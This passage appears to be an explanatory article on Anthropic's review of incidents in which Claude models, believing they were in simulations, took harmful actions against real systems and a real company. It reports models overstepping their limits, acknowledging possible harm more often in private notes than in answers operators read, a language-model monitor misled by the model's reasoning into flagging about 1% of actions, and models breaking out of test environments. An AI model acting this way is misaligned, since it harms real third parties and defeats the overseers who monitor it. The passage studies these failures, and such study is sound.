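|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1% | 79% |
| Internal research model, while investigating | 31% | 66% |

The models could evidently recognise signs of reality, but the gap for Mythos 5 exaggerates its bias. The researchers asked the fresh copies about every item, whereas Mythos 5 did not consider the question in 27% of cases during its run. The copies also saw each item without the earlier context, which included the instruction that the environment was a simulation. An agent told this has good reason to need stronger evidence that something is real. The research model was already discussing whether its world was real, so its smaller gap is the fairer comparison.

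Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence. In reruns of the point shortly before Mythos 5 committed itself to publishing the software, stronger signs of reality raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%, even though it recognised the evidence far more often.

This suggests that a mistaken belief was not the whole cause. But when Mythos 5 was told outright that the connection led to the public internet, it did not publish the software by its original route in any rerun, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it. Mythos 5 may have avoided targets it knew to be real but continued if there was any room for doubt, which would explain both results.

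Its answers to questions also changed with the circumstances. Soon after it committed to the plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the software, it almost never did. It was about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% versus 13%) when the question came as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Tools that interpret a model's internal activity showed weak signs of doubts it didn't write down, but Anthropic considers these results inconclusive.

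Beliefs about reality had a clearer effect on the research model. It stopped in every rerun when the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none when they inserted one that it was simulated. Without an insertion, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns that began from the point where it had originally stopped. In its July report, Anthropic had treated the original stop as an encouraging sign that newer models respond better, but the reruns suggest that the stop may have been luck.

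The research model also seems to have been looking for a reason to continue. When the test was rerun with instructions that let the model abandon a broken task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. Without that option, it could finish only by finding another target, and believing it was in a simulation made more targets acceptable to it.

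### How doubt about reality causes harm

When a system mistakes real use for a test, the harm depends on what it does when it judges that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software did no damage when it made this error, since the car just ran more cleanly. Mythos 5 did damage because it treated being in a simulation as permission to do things it would otherwise have judged wrong.

An agent can cause this kind of harm even when it is unsure and its estimate is roughly right. In one follow-up, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was still proceeding, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2%. Even if 5% had been accurate, attacking at those odds would hit a real target about once in 20 attempts. A household robot that is 99% sure the child beside the stove is simulated should still stop, because stopping does almost no harm if the child is simulated.

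Training may make the error more likely. Anthropic suggests that its models may lean towards judging a situation to be simulated when they are uncertain, because so many of their training environments are. Robots that learn mostly in simulators could acquire the same tendency, and would then need strong evidence to judge a situation real.

Better simulators would make such evidence scarcer. If simulation and reality were indistinguishable, a robot that started out 99% sure it was in a simulation would remain 99% sure on every real job. An agent that is careless when it thinks it is in a simulation would then be careless everywhere, including in tests, where people could at least discover the problem before deployment. It would be more dangerous if an agent behaved well in tests for some other reason and then dismissed an unfamiliar real emergency as staged.

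Clear limits on an agent's actions can help whether or not it knows that its surroundings are real. In reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was an established business made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and a similar note from the operator cut it to zero. But such limits can become less effective during a long task. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

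A model's false belief can also mislead the systems that monitor it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

This failure is hard to test for in a simulator. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulated internet, where Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The results show that the models consider some harmful actions acceptable in a simulation, but not how often they would mistake the real internet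 for one, because the test didn't include the real internet.

### Selection and instructions

If a system recognises its tests and behaves well in them, the test results won't reveal it, and people will find out only if they also measure the system elsewhere. Volkswagen had sold affected cars since the 2009 model year, five years before the study by CAFEE, the university centre that measured them. According to CAFEE's slides (2019), the project had about $69,387 in funding, and serendipity played a major role. The known cases therefore can't be used to estimate how many systems do this.

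Luck also affected which AI incidents came to light. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed nothing. The first search missed the January incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar severity, which is good evidence that such cases were rare at Anthropic. But the search didn't measure how often a model mistakes reality for a simulation and happens to do no harm.

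The instructions make it hard to attribute the mistakes to the models' own judgement. Telling an agent that it is in a simulation without internet access gives it a strong reason to explain away signs of the internet, and Anthropic acknowledges that a correct description might have changed what the models did. Anthropic's reruns changed the evidence at particular moments but kept most of each original transcript, including the model's earlier commitments. In all four incidents, the model had to work out whether its world was real after its testers had given it false information.
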